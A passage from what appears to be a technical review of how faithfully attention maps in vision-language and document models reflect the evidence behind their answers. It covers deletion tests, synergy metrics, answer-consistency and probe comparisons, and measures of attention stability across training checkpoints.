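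Another possible cause is the unit of removal. Saifullah and colleagues removed or restored whole words, while Souibgui and colleagues hid image areas. A pixel mask can cut through "1,200.00" and leave only "1,2" visible, or keep the amount and hide the word "Total". The boxes around connected regions reduce this risk but do not eliminate it.

*AnswerMap* suggests that the threshold is not the whole explanation. It used only each method's ranking of the cells and removed the same number for every method, yet raw attention still did much worse than occlusion. The kind of model and the unit of removal are therefore more likely causes, but this evidence is indirect because the images were photographs. A direct test would apply both ways of scoring to LayoutLMv3 and Pix2Struct on the same pages, and remove the same printed words from both models' inputs to separate the effects of unit and model.

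### Pages unlike those in training

All of these tests give the model pages that look different from the ones it was trained on. If the answer changes, the cause may be the missing information or the page's strange appearance. The sufficiency test on Pix2Struct is the most extreme case, because the raw-attention masks hid between 62 and 96 per cent of each page. Pix2Struct was pretrained on partly masked screenshots, but that may not have prepared it to answer questions from a few small boxes.

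Souibgui and colleagues write that their fine-tuned Pix2Struct answered the questions about masked pages, but they don't make clear whether this version was trained on masked pages. If it was, it would have been more used to masks like those from their own training method than to attention masks. Otherwise, some of the loss of accuracy under every mask may come from the model's unfamiliarity with masked pages.

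Masking random regions helps to measure this effect. In the test on TextVQA, greying random cells changed 8.2 per cent of the answers, but only 3.3 per cent when the cells avoided everything that any of the maps had selected. Random cells therefore seem to change answers mostly when they happen to cover useful parts of the image. The strange appearance of grey cells can explain only a small part of the 48.8 per cent for occlusion. This conclusion does not extend to masks that hide most of a page.

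Saifullah and colleagues instead looked for the replacement that reduces the model's performance least. They replaced 10, 25, 40 or 80 per cent of the input at random and compared several options, including an average image, a random image and the special token that hides words in pretraining. They reasoned that every option removes the information, so any additional loss of performance probably occurs because the replacement is unfamiliar to the model. For LayoutLMv3, performance fell least when patches were replaced with the average image and words with the special token. These were the best of the options tested, but they may still be unfamiliar to the model.

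Editing the page would avoid much of the problem. An invoice with 1,300.00 in place of 1,200.00, in the same typeface, still looks ordinary. If the answer changed to match, the model must have relied on that figure, even if it could have worked out the total from the other lines. Neither of the two document studies tested maps this way.

### Tests that favour certain maps

A test that removes parts of the input may favour methods that make their maps by removing parts of the input. Saifullah and colleagues used the same replacements and the same grouping into words and patches for both. One of their metrics is the correlation, over all pieces k, between

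the map's score for k and f(x) − f(x without k).

Feature ablation's score is the same fall in probability that the metric compares scores against, so the correlation should be close to 1 whatever the model does. Occlusion computes a very similar score by removing slightly larger pieces of the page. Both did considerably better on this metric than the other methods.

Several of the faithfulness metrics ranked the methods in much the same order, which Saifullah and colleagues think justifies more confidence in the results. But these metrics use the same replacements and groupings, so we would expect some agreement even if those choices were poor. Raw attention maps aren't made by removing parts of the page, so they lack the advantage that removal-based maps have on these tests. This makes their high rank more impressive, although they may still benefit from marking the answer itself.

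Results from *AnswerMap* suggest that occlusion's lead is not just an artefact of using grey both to make the maps and to test them. The occlusion maps were made by covering cells in grey, but they did equally well when the deletion test blurred the cells instead, with 49.0 per cent of answers changed.

The study's own method did better still, at 53.4 per cent. It cuts the image into horizontal and vertical strips, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the strip contains what the question is about. A cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. A map can evidently do well in a deletion test without being made by deletion, though the best result here came from the method the researchers were proposing.

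On the invoice with two totals, this method can score blank areas as highly as the totals themselves. If the rows and columns that contain the two figures all get a probability of 0.9, the map gives 0.81 to both figures and to the two places where the row of one figure crosses the column of the other.

Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, object to deletion tests for a different reason. A model asked "Is there a tennis racket?" may remain confident after a tester removes the region that people marked as the evidence, because the question alone suggests the answer. Ky and colleagues argue that the test then gives a perfect map a bad score.

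Whether the map is perfect depends on what it is supposed to show. If the model guessed from the question, a map that highlights the racket is not faithful, and the bad score is correct. But if the model could have answered from either the question or the photograph, the racket may have contributed without being necessary. A deletion test cannot distinguish these two cases. The problem is more serious for document models that use OCR, because covering the printed total on the page leaves 1,200.00 in the recognised text.

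Their alternative measures how much the model needs the image and the words together. For a given set of image regions and question words, it computes

f(both removed) − f(regions removed) − f(words removed) + f(nothing removed).

Suppose the model gives 1,200.00 a probability of 0.90 when it sees the full invoice and question. If removing the printed total, the word "total" from the question, or both lowers the probability to 0.10, the result is 0.10 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.90 = 0.80. If the model ignores the page, removing only the printed total leaves the probability at 0.90, and the result is 0.10 − 0.90 − 0.10 + 0.90 = 0. The complete score averages such results over removals and restorations of different sizes.

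On this measure, Ky and colleagues found that methods based on attention did better than newer methods designed for vision-language models. However, the best of them, AttnLRP, traces relevance backwards through the model instead of reading the attention weights directly, and they did not test raw attention.

Saifullah and colleagues rejected two of their own metrics after seeing the results. One restores the pieces from least to most important and scores a map 1 if the probability rises at every step and 0 otherwise. Even slight noise can interrupt the rise, so most maps scored 0. The other metric gave nearly the same score to almost every method.

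One good way to check a test is to include a model that should pass it. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) did this for heatmaps of medical images. The study compared the heatmaps with regions that radiologists had marked and with displaced copies of such regions, and covered each of 256 patches in turn to see whether the patches highlighted in the heatmap mattered. Every vision-language model failed at least one of the three checks, but classifiers trained on chest radiographs passed all three, so the checks could be passed. For documents, a comparable control would be a model trained on artificial invoices in which only the total line predicts the answer. A good test should score a map highlighting that line high and a map highlighting the logo low.

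## Attention in vision-language models: finding the evidence and answering correctly

An attention map can highlight the right part of the page even if it poorly reflects what the model relied on. People use attention in vision-language models to locate the evidence for an answer, so that someone can check it, and to decide whether to trust an answer without checking.

An attention map can be good for locating evidence but useless for deciding which answers to trust. Suppose a model reads the total from 100 invoices, and its map is brightest over the printed total on 90 of them. The model answers correctly on 72 of those 90 and on 8 of the other 10. The map usually locates the total, but the model is right 80 per cent of the time in both groups, so the map doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

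### Deeper layers attend to the evidence

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, compared attention with the image regions that people had marked as evidence for each question. The images were document pages, receipts, infographics and photographs containing text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image, and layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention. In the examples shown, layers 16 to 26 concentrated on a few small areas that matched the marked evidence.

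They scored the maps by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen evidence patch gets more attention than a randomly chosen patch from the rest of the image. On a scale of 0 to 100, a random map scores 50. The table gives averages over the four sets of images.

| Attention taken from | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Gemma3-4B | Gemma3-27B |
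|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 68.5 | 57.0 | 59.5 | 61.8 |
| First half of the layers | 59.4 | 51.3 | 56.5 | 55.4 |
| Second half of the layers | 79.5 | 67.6 | 65.9 | 68.1 |
| Final layer | 75.2 | 65.7 | 51.2 | 58.2 |
| Selected layers | 85.2 | 79.1 | 80.0 | 81.2 |

The selected layers did best in every model, but finding them required labelled evidence. Liu and colleagues scored each layer on 100 questions about text in photographs and kept the best tenth (three of the 28 layers in the smaller Qwen model). The selection evidently carried over to other material, since three of the four test sets were not used to make it. In Gemma3-4B, the final layer's map was barely better than chance.

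If a page has 1,000 patches and ten hold the evidence, even a map that scores 85 ranks an average evidence patch below about 150 patches that hold none. Such a map narrows the search but often won't isolate one line of an invoice.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Magnifying What Matters*, found a similar pattern in images made up entirely of text. They printed long passages onto pages, asked four models questions about them, and measured the attention from the last token of the question to each patch. In roughly the first half of the layers, evidence patches got no more attention than the average patch. From the middle layers on, their share rose sharply and stayed high through the last layer. Many heads in the upper half of each model showed this pattern, so it did not depend on a few unusual heads. One of the four models, Glyph, is a further-trained version of another, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking,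 so these are closer to three independent cases than four.

### Choosing or training heads to find a source

Other researchers build tools that use attention to cite sources. *MultAttnAttrib* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) takes a question, its answer and a long document of text and images, and uses selected attention heads to find the passage or picture that supports the answer. To select the heads, the researchers use labelled examples. They run the model on each original document, then on a copy that replaces the evidence with content of the same size from another document. A head scores highly if its attention to that place falls after the swap.

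For example, suppose a head gives the printed total on an invoice a weight of 0.30, and this falls to 0.05 when an unrelated line replaces the total. The head's score is the difference, 0.25. A head that gives the lower right corner 0.30 whatever is printed there scores 0. The procedure therefore removes heads that would produce a convincing map from position alone. Ranking heads only by their attention to the evidence would keep them.

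The method is "training-free" in that it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but it needs labelled evidence to choose the heads and to set the thresholds above which a passage or image counts as a source. Tran and colleagues report that it beat most methods that ask the same model, Qwen3-VL-30B, to name its sources, and took about a seventh of the time. They also report that it matched GPT 5.4. They built the test set themselves and took the labelled examples from it, so the method might do worse on other kinds of document.

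Zhou, Kil and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Inherent Visual Grounding in Multimodal LLMs for Text-Rich Images*, train the attention itself. Their system, Doc-AGround, adds a special token between the question and the answer and uses that token's attention to the page as the map. Each attention head's weight in the map depends on how closely the question words it links to the image match those the whole model links to the image. They trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 71,000 questions with marked evidence, using a penalty that grows as the map departs from the marked patches.

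Location scores measure intersection over union, the area shared by the highlighted and marked regions divided by the total area they cover. On DocVQA, Doc-AGround scored 80.2 out of 100, while the same base model trained to write out box coordinates scored 28.5. On TRINS, a set of document images that neither model had trained on, they scored 83.2 and 53.8. The paper gives identical scores for a version of Doc-AGround that also discards patches without recognised text, so this filter may have contributed to the results, though it added only about two points in a separate comparison.

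These are strong results, and they show that attention can locate evidence in documents after the model is trained on marked evidence. But the main comparisons do not include the untrained model's attention. The map also comes from the added token, while the answer comes from later tokens that have their own attention weights. The model could therefore place the map correctly over the total and still take the answer from somewhere else.

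### The right region and the wrong answer

Liu and colleagues also separated the questions that each model answered correctly from those it got wrong. In both groups, evidence patches received much more attention than the rest of the image in the deeper layers. They call this "seeing but not believing" and conclude that models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it. In one example, a model attended to the marked region but wrongly connected the brand Logitech with the phrase "nano receiver". Liu and colleagues suspect that the brand and the phrase often occur together in the training text.

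Well-placed attention isn't enough to show that a model "perceives" the evidence. A model that misreads 1,200.00 as 1,700.00 may attend to the same patch as one that reads it correctly. So when the attention is well placed but the answer is wrong, the model could have misread the evidence or failed to use what it read. On the invoice, it could also have read all three amounts near the bright spot and chosen the subtotal.

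Zeng and colleagues found almost the same thing with printed passages. When the models answered wrongly, their attention to the evidence still rose in the middle layers and stayed well above their attention to other text. Attention to the evidence was somewhat lower than for right answers, most visibly in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Glyph, so where attention falls may be a weak sign of correctness in some models. The scoring may have hidden part of the difference. An answer counted as right only if it contained the reference answer, so some "wrong" answers may have been correct but worded differently.

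Zeng and colleagues tested whether the models could do better with evidence they had already located. They reprinted the pages with the marked evidence one and a half times as large and tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,000 questions.

| | Right with enlarged evidence | Wrong with enlarged evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the plain page | 26.0% | 5.5% |
| Wrong on the plain page | 21.9% | 46.6% |

Enlarging the evidence raised accuracy from 31.5 to 47.9 per cent. The paper's text describes the 21.9 per cent that were corrected as a share of the wrong answers, but the four figures add up to 100, so they must be shares of all the questions. Enlarging the evidence therefore corrected about 32 per cent of the wrong answers and made about 17 per cent of the right ones wrong.

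Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that the main difficulty is using the evidence, since the model had already found it. But larger print is easier to read, and print that is larger than its surroundings marks which words matter. Enlarging the whole page, or an irrelevant passage, would help separate these explanations. Many failures had some other cause, since nearly half the answers stayed wrong even when the evidence stood out.

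Both groups used their findings to improve answers. Zeng and colleagues use the model's attention to choose which words to enlarge, and report gains on nine sets of questions. Liu and colleagues darken the areas that get little attention and ask the question again. Across eight models, this raised the share of exactly right answers by an average of 5.7 percentage points.

That gain does not prove that the models had attended to the evidence all along, because half of the eight models were not tested with their own attention maps. Extracting attention from LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 used too much memory, so Liu and colleagues highlighted the images for these models using attention from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The largest gain, from 38.5 to 49.6 per cent, was in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. This shows that one model can benefit from highlighting based on another model's attention, but it does not show where LLaVA-NeXT-7B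 itself attended.

The highlighted image also came with an added instruction to use only words from the picture, and that instruction alone could produce more exact matches. A fairer comparison would give the same instruction with the plain image and with an image highlighted at random.

### Sharp attention and consistent answers

People may also trust an answer because the map has one tight bright spot, on the assumption that a model that concentrates on something knows what it is doing. Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, tested this assumption on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. One of their measures of sharpness was entropy,

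H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the image's attention that falls on patch i. With four patches, equal shares give an entropy of 1.39. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. The other measure counted how many separate clusters the most attended patches formed.

On 3,090 questions about objects, counting, positions and open-ended topics, neither measure had any visible relation to correctness. The correlation was 0.001 for the number of clusters (95 per cent confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy (−0.047 to 0.024). In one example, PaliGemma was shown a photograph of a dog in a red collar, and its attention was tightly concentrated, but it answered that the dog had no collar. Attention was scattered for 22 per cent of correct answers, often on questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was raining.

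These measures ignore where the attention falls. The entropy is 0.17 whether the attention weight of 0.97 is on the invoice total or on the logo. The result is good evidence that a sharp map is not a reason to trust an answer, but it does not show whether attention to the correct region predicts a correct answer. Pooling several kinds of question could also hide a relation within one of them.

A classifier that used all of the attention data could predict, to some extent, whether an answer was correct. Mann and colleagues trained a small neural network on the attention that each of LLaVA's 32 layers gave to each of 576 image patches, a total of 18,432 numbers per question. Its AUROC was 0.725, where 0.5 is chance, so it scored a correct answer higher than a wrong one about 73 per cent of the time. A person looking at a heatmap could not extract this signal, and a simpler classifier with 11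 summary features was right only 52 to 55 per cent of the time.

Agreement among repeated answers predicted correctness better than attention did. Mann and colleagues had each model answer the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and measured how often the answers agreed. Agreement had a correlation of 0.429 with correctness, though the paper gives no confidence interval. When all ten answers agreed, the answer was right 90.8 per cent of the time. In the comparison with the neural network, agreement had an AUROC of 0.784, a fairly small lead over the best use of attention, and it took ten times as much computation.

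Agreement also has a weakness, since a model that misreads a blurred 1,200.00 the same way every time will still give consistent answers. So will the chest-radiograph model that answered Yes regardless of the image. Consistent answers are a reason to expect correct answers on questions like those tested, but no reason to think the answers came from the page.

Another alternative is a probe, a classifier that predicts from the model's internal vectors whether the answer is right. Mann and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.956, 0.738 and 0.971 for the three models on 1,000 questions about whether an object is present. They report identical figures for a set of 90 open-ended questions, which is hard to explain unless one column is a mistake or the sets were combined. On TextVQA, the set closest to documents, the probes scored between 0.721 and 0.852, and for PaliGemma the probability of the answer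 predicted correctness better than the probe did.

The same group has reported these experiments in more than one paper, with the same main figures, so the papers are not independent evidence. The three models are also small (3 to 7 billion parameters) and date from 2023 and 2024. Liu and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues provide better support than the repeated reports do, because they used newer models and reached a compatible conclusion by measuring location.

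### When the image and the text disagree

The total attention to the image may be more informative than how that attention is distributed across it. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, gave four open models a photograph with a short text that contradicted it. For example, the photograph might show a red bus while the text called it blue. For the last token of the prompt, they measured the visual share, which is its attention to the image divided by its total attention to the image and the text after it. They left out the tokens before the image because these often act as attention sinks.

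A low visual share predicted that the model would follow the false text. The AUROC was 0.69 for InternVL3-8B, 0.71 for LLaVA-1.6-7B, and 0.77 for both Qwen2-VL-7B and a much smaller LLaVA model. This means that if one answer followed the text and another followed the image, the answer that followed the text had the lower visual share 69 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Since the text was always false, a low visual share also predicted mistakes in this experiment.

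Basavaraj and Chandel draw no causal conclusion, with good reason. An object that is small or hard to recognise could both lower the visual share and make the model follow the text. Some answers that seemed to follow the text also reflected a tendency to give a particular answer, such as "blue", regardless of its source. When the researchers swapped what the photograph showed and what the text claimed, the models gave the same answer both times in 28 to 41 per cent of cases.

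The changes in attention were small. In three of the four models, the visual share rose by about one percentage point, averaged over all layers, when the text contradicted the photograph. These models still followed the false text in 35 to 62 per cent of cases.

The experiment used photographs, but similar conflicts are common when a model receives both a page image and its OCR text. For example, the OCR software may misread 1,200.00 as 1,700.00. A low visual share might then be a sign that the answer came from the OCR text. This would need testing on pages before anyone relied on it, since the OCR text is usually right and agrees with the image.

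### Changing the attention itself

These comparisons all relate attention to something else without changing it. To test whether a link matters, a researcher can block it by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others, as Serrano and Smith did in text classifiers. In the earlier example with four patches, blocking the link to the amount raises the weight on "Total" from 0.22 to 0.58, and the weights on the margin and the logo from 0.08 to 0.21 each.

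Covering the amount on the page removes it from the whole model, while blocking the link removes only one route from the amount to the answer. If covering the amount changes the answer but blocking the link does not, the amount probably reached the answer through another token, such as "Total". Unlike an attention map, blocking the link in a few layers at a time can show where the transfer happens.

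A researcher can also disable a whole head by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many pages. The average usually disrupts the model less, because a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the later layers received in training. If the answer stays the same, the head may still have contributed to it, since other heads can supply the same information.

The studies in this section come close to running these tests but don't quite do so. Tran and colleagues swapped the evidence and measured how the attention changed, which shows that a head responds to the content of the evidence but not whether the answer depends on that head. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the 30 per cent of heads with the highest weights, the average score for map quality hardly changed, at 83.1 instead of 83.3. With only the lowest 30 per cent, it fell to 77.7. These scores measure how well the map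 finds the evidence, and the surprisingly good result for the lowest-weighted heads suggests that training had spread this ability across many heads.

Mann and colleagues measured answer accuracy and found that masking the 30 per cent of patches with the most attention lowered it by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. The main text gives no figure for masking as many random patches, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from choosing the patches by attention. Still, the result is compatible with the lack of correlation between how sharp an attention map is and whether the answer is correct. A model may need the attended patches for both right and wrong answers, in which case masking them would lower accuracy even though the map's shape does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

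They also disabled individual units in the internal vectors, choosing those that a probe had found predictive of correctness. LLaVA lost four right answers out of 200 with five such units disabled, and none with five random units disabled. In PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, disabling about half the units in a layer made almost no difference. Part of a model can evidently predict correctness without being necessary for it, and the same may be true of heads chosen because they attend to the evidence.

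### Attention compared with newer explanation methods

Ky and colleagues compared eight explanation methods with random maps, using their measure of how much a model needs the highlighted image regions and question words together. Three of the methods adapt attention, and two, LLaVA-CAM and TAM, were designed for vision-language models. The table shows average scores over three models and three sets of questions.

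| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP (relevance traced back through attention) | 0.102 |
| Attention rollout | 0.101 |
| Rollout combined with gradients | 0.099 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 |
| TAM | 0.081 |
| Random | 0.073 |

The comparison controlled for differences between models and datasets. Ky and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-CAM and TAM scored low because they behave like object detectors and highlight whatever stands out in the picture. Their maps would then be plausible but not necessarily faithful.

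The margins are small, however. Random maps reach more than 70 per cent of the best score, and scores varied far more between questions than between methods. Rollout's high rank is also surprising, because it did little better than random cells in the deletion test on photographs containing text. But that test removed only parts of the image, while this one also uses each method's ranking of the question words. When Ky and colleagues tested the image and the words separately, the two rankings of the methods were unrelated (Kendall's τ = −0.06).

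None of the question sets consists of document pages. The comparison is a reason to try adapted attention before a newer explainer, but it did not include raw attention, so it does not support using the ordinary heatmap.

### Models that do not release their attention

All these uses of attention require access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models generally do not provide. Liu and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, and Ky and colleagues left out closed models because explainers cannot be used directly without the internal values.

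Customers of a closed model can still cover parts of a page or ask the same question ten times, because both tests need only the model's answers. Basavaraj and Chandel ran their false-text test on Gemini 3.8 Flash without access to its attention or probabilities. On 500 questions, its accuracy fell from 96.8 per cent with a correct text to 60.2 per cent with a false one.

Another option is to ask the model where it found the answer. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o, an older closed model, scored 1.8 out of 100 on DocVQA when it had to write the coordinates of the evidence itself, and 82.1 when it could choose from boxes supplied by OCR software. But the chosen box is a second answer from the model, and it may mark the right place on the page even if the model didn't rely on that place to produce its first answer.

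Someone could also run an open model on the same invoice and show its attention map beside the closed model's answer. The map might well help a reviewer find the total, as maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B helped LLaVA-NeXT. But the map would be evidence only about the open model's attention, even if both models answered 1,200.00.

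## Consistency of attention across training epochs: how it is measured and what has been observed

Epoch consistency is how similar a model's attention maps for the same page and question are from one training checkpoint to the next. Some people take a high score as a sign that the model bases its answers on the page. Researchers have no standard way to calculate it, and whether a model's attention looks stable can depend on the measure they choose.

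### What has to stay the same

The comparison isolates the effect of training only if the page, the question, the layer, the heads and the output token all stay the same, along with every step from weights to heatmap. Let a_t be the map at checkpoint t, with its weights rescaled to add up to 1, and let s be a measure of similarity between two maps. With T checkpoints, the epoch consistency for one page and question is

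1/(T − 1) × Σ s(a_t, a_{t+1}), summed over t from 1 to T − 1.

Averaging this over many pages and questions gives a score for the model.

Attention maps from two epochs may differ only because the model produced different output tokens, which is easy to overlook. For example, if the model answers 1,000.00 at epoch 5 and 1,200.00 at epoch 10, the two maps are for different text. Feeding both checkpoints the same answer and recording their attention as they process it removes this difference.

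Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, compared checkpoints of a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from before and after training that rewarded it for attending to the parts of an image that its written reasoning mentioned. After training, the model's own reasoning was about a third shorter and referred to larger regions. When both checkpoints processed the same 200 pieces of reasoning, the share of image attention on the mentioned regions stayed at 0.462 in the two heads used for the reward and rose only from 0.612 to 0.621 across all heads in that layer. The model had mostly learned to write about places it already attended to. Comparing the checkpoints only on text they had each written could have made this look like a change in attention.

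Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints can also miss slow drift. If a tenth of the attention moves from the logo to the total in every epoch, each pair of neighbours looks similar, but after ten epochs all of it has moved. Also comparing each checkpoint with the final one would reveal this. Since an epoch can contain ten parameter updates or several hundred, papers should report the number of updates alongside the score, as well as the learning rate, which sets their size.

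### Other kinds of consistency

Researchers use "consistency" for several other comparisons, and evidence about one of them is not evidence about the rest.

| Consistency across | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | Amount of training | Training run, page, question |
| Random seeds | Starting values, order of examples | Training data, page, question |
| Altered copies | The image, for example by added noise | Model, question |
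| Layers | Layer from which the map comes | Model, page, question |
| Explanation methods | Way of making the map | Model, page, question |
| Sampled answers | Random choice of words | Model, page, question |

Comparison across random seeds is the easiest to confuse with comparison across epochs, because both involve several sets of parameters. Checkpoints from one run share a training history, which guarantees some similarity between them. Models trained from different seeds have no such link, and the third head in one need not have the same function as the third head in another. *Learning Dynamics of Attention* (2019) shows maps from models that started from different seeds and answered questions about simple scenes with similar accuracy. Wiegreffe and Pinter also compared seeds, by training text classifiers repeatedly.

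*Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023) compares a model's attention on clean photographs with its attention on corrupted versions of them. Nguyen and Loy compare attention across layers. In their example of a passage that crosses a page break, attention at layer 19 is still concentrated on the passage in the model with their module, but partly scattered over irrelevant text in the model without it. Both models had finished training, so the maps do not show how their attention developed. Mann and colleagues measured agreement among repeated answers, without using attention maps.

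*ATCON* (Mirzazadeh, Dubost and colleagues, 2022) trains a model so that two explanation methods agree. The title calls this "attention consistency", but the maps are computed from gradients in convolutional networks, using Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. The procedure makes a Grad-CAM map of an image, masks the image according to the Guided Backpropagation map, and makes a second Grad-CAM map from the masked image. It then adjusts the network, without labels, to raise the correlation between the two Grad-CAM maps.

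With small training sets, Mirzazadeh and colleagues' method raised F1 by 6.6 points on video clips of hospital patients and by 2.9 points on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs. Agreement between two methods' maps can therefore be a useful training target. They apply it only after ordinary training, because the network must already have learned something meaningful for the procedure to work well. However, once training rewards agreement, that agreement is weaker evidence that either map is faithful.

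### Three measures of similarity

Suppose the maps of the invoice cover four regions, and the attention at epochs 5 and 10 is as follows. The last column is an alternative result for epoch 10.

| Region | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 10, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Table of items | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Subtotal | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

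Rank correlation compares only the order of the regions. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of regions and d is the difference between a region's two ranks. From epoch 5 to epoch 10, the order stays the same, so every d is 0 and ρ is 1. In the alternative, the table and the subtotal swap places, which gives two differences of 1 and lowers ρ to 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

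Total variation distance measures how much attention has moved:

TV = ½ Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two weights on region i. It is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps with no region in common. Between epochs 5 and 10, it is ½ × (0.02 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.10) = 0.10, so a tenth of the attention has moved. In the alternative, it is only 0.03. The alternative is therefore the more stable result by total variation and the less stable by rank correlation.

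Overlap of the top regions is the share of the brightest regions that two maps have in common. The total and the table are the two brightest regions at both epoch 5 and epoch 10, so the overlap is 100 per cent. In the alternative case, the overlap is 50 per cent for the top two regions and 100 per cent for the top one, so the result can depend greatly on how many regions are compared.

Researchers also use the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure for comparing pictures. It combines the means, variances and covariance of two maps, and adds small constants to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) uses constants of 0.01 and 0.03, which are not small for a sparse map. When two maps over 196 patches each have all their attention on a single patch, and the two patches differ, the total variation distance between the maps is 1, the largest possible.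 Yet with these constants, their SSIM calculated over the whole map is about 0.75, because both maps are zero on the other 194 patches. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that one explanation method had a high SSIM across training runs because its maps were sparse.

### How a constant background raises the score

An attention sink can make a map look stable while the rest of it changes completely. For example, if a blank corner receives 90 per cent of the attention at two checkpoints, the maps can look similar even if the other 10 per cent has moved elsewhere.

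| Region | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 5, without corner | Epoch 10, without corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank corner | 0.90 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Logo | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Table of items | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The total variation distance between the full maps is 0.07, less than the 0.10 between the maps that both favoured the total. But if we remove the corner and rescale the other weights, the distance is 0.70. In general, if a fixed background receives a share β of the attention in both maps, the distance between the full maps is 1 − β times the distance between the rescaled remaining parts.

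Rank correlation has a similar problem when a page has many unimportant patches. Suppose the patch covering the total falls from the brightest of 196 to the darkest, and the others keep their order, each moving up one rank. ρ is still 0.97. Sinks also inflate the overlap of the top regions. If the same eight sinks are among the ten brightest patches at both checkpoints, the overlap is at least 80 per cent, regardless of where the other two patches are.

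On value-added-tax invoices that shared one template, *Graph Convolution for Multimodal Information Extraction from Visually Rich Documents* (2019) found that attention usually concentrated on one fixed piece of text containing an address, whichever piece of text the attention came from. The paper suggests that the model used the address as an anchor to locate everything else. If so, the address helped the model without being the evidence for most of the fields. On documents with varied layouts, attention went more to nearby text and to keywords such as "amount". A test on a single template could therefore give a much higher consistency score than a test on mixed invoices.

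Vision-language models also have background attention patterns. Berger and colleagues found disproportionately high attention near the image border in all four models they examined, whereas the regions people mark as relevant lie mostly towards the centre. Attention was most concentrated in a corner in each model, though not always the same corner. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) averaged attention maps over a large set of photographs, which should blur whatever varies between them. The averaged maps still showed unwanted bright spots for three common ways of training a vision transformer. They were clearer for a model with registers, which are extra tokens that let the model store general information outside the image patches. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024) found much the same attention pattern for different input images in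 a transformer that generates pictures.

One way to reduce the effect is to compute, at each checkpoint, the ratio Lin and colleagues use to compare the map for a question with the map for a general description. Comparing maps for different questions at the same checkpoint is also useful. If the maps for "What is the total amount?" and "Who sent this invoice?" have a rank correlation of 0.95, then a correlation of 0.96 between epochs is almost no evidence of how the model handles either question.

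Daroya and colleagues go further and count some changes in favour of a map. They argue that an explanation should stay the same when an alteration to the image leaves the model's prediction unchanged, and should change when the prediction changes. To test the second requirement, they compare maps from saved training checkpoints whose predictions differ from the final model's. Their overall score is

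COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity),

where sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM over the cases in which the prediction changed. A map that never changes has a consistency of 1, a sensitivity of 0 and an overall score of 0. They applied this to other explanation methods and not to attention weights, but attention maps could be scored the same way.

The requirement that attention change whenever the answer changes is too strict for some pages, because a model that stops misreading a total can rightly keep its attention on the same patch. It would still be useful to report epoch consistency separately for checkpoints that give the same answer and checkpoints that give different ones. If the two figures are equal over many questions, the maps do not reflect what changes the answers.

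### How attention changes during training

Attention usually has no useful pattern at the start of training. *ConViT* (2021) averaged the maps of an image classifier over 100 photographs and found that they looked essentially random before training. After training, most heads in the first layer attended to the patch they were updating and its surroundings, while heads in the tenth layer connected distant parts of the image.

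*Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding* (Kuo, Katz and Barbu, 2020) shows attention maps from successive training epochs. Its network controls an agent on a small grid and has a separate module for each word of a command. For "Walk to a small cylinder while spinning", the maps were uniform or random at first. The "cylinder" module then learned to pick out the right shape, and the "small" module took longer. At one stage, it could find the smaller cylinders but did not yet order them correctly by size.

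In Kuo and colleagues' network, a map that was still changing reflected a distinction the network had not yet learned. However, the network's modules can communicate only through these maps, so attention has a much more direct role than in an ordinary document model. Kuo and colleagues also show the sequence of maps only as pictures for one command, without a similarity score.

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) tracked attention in a small transformer as it learned an artificial language. They recorded attention every 1,000 training steps and averaged it over 100 sentences with the same grammatical form. The model received new sentences at every step, so there were no epochs. By step 1,000, around the time the model mastered the grammar, attention was concentrated on only a few words.

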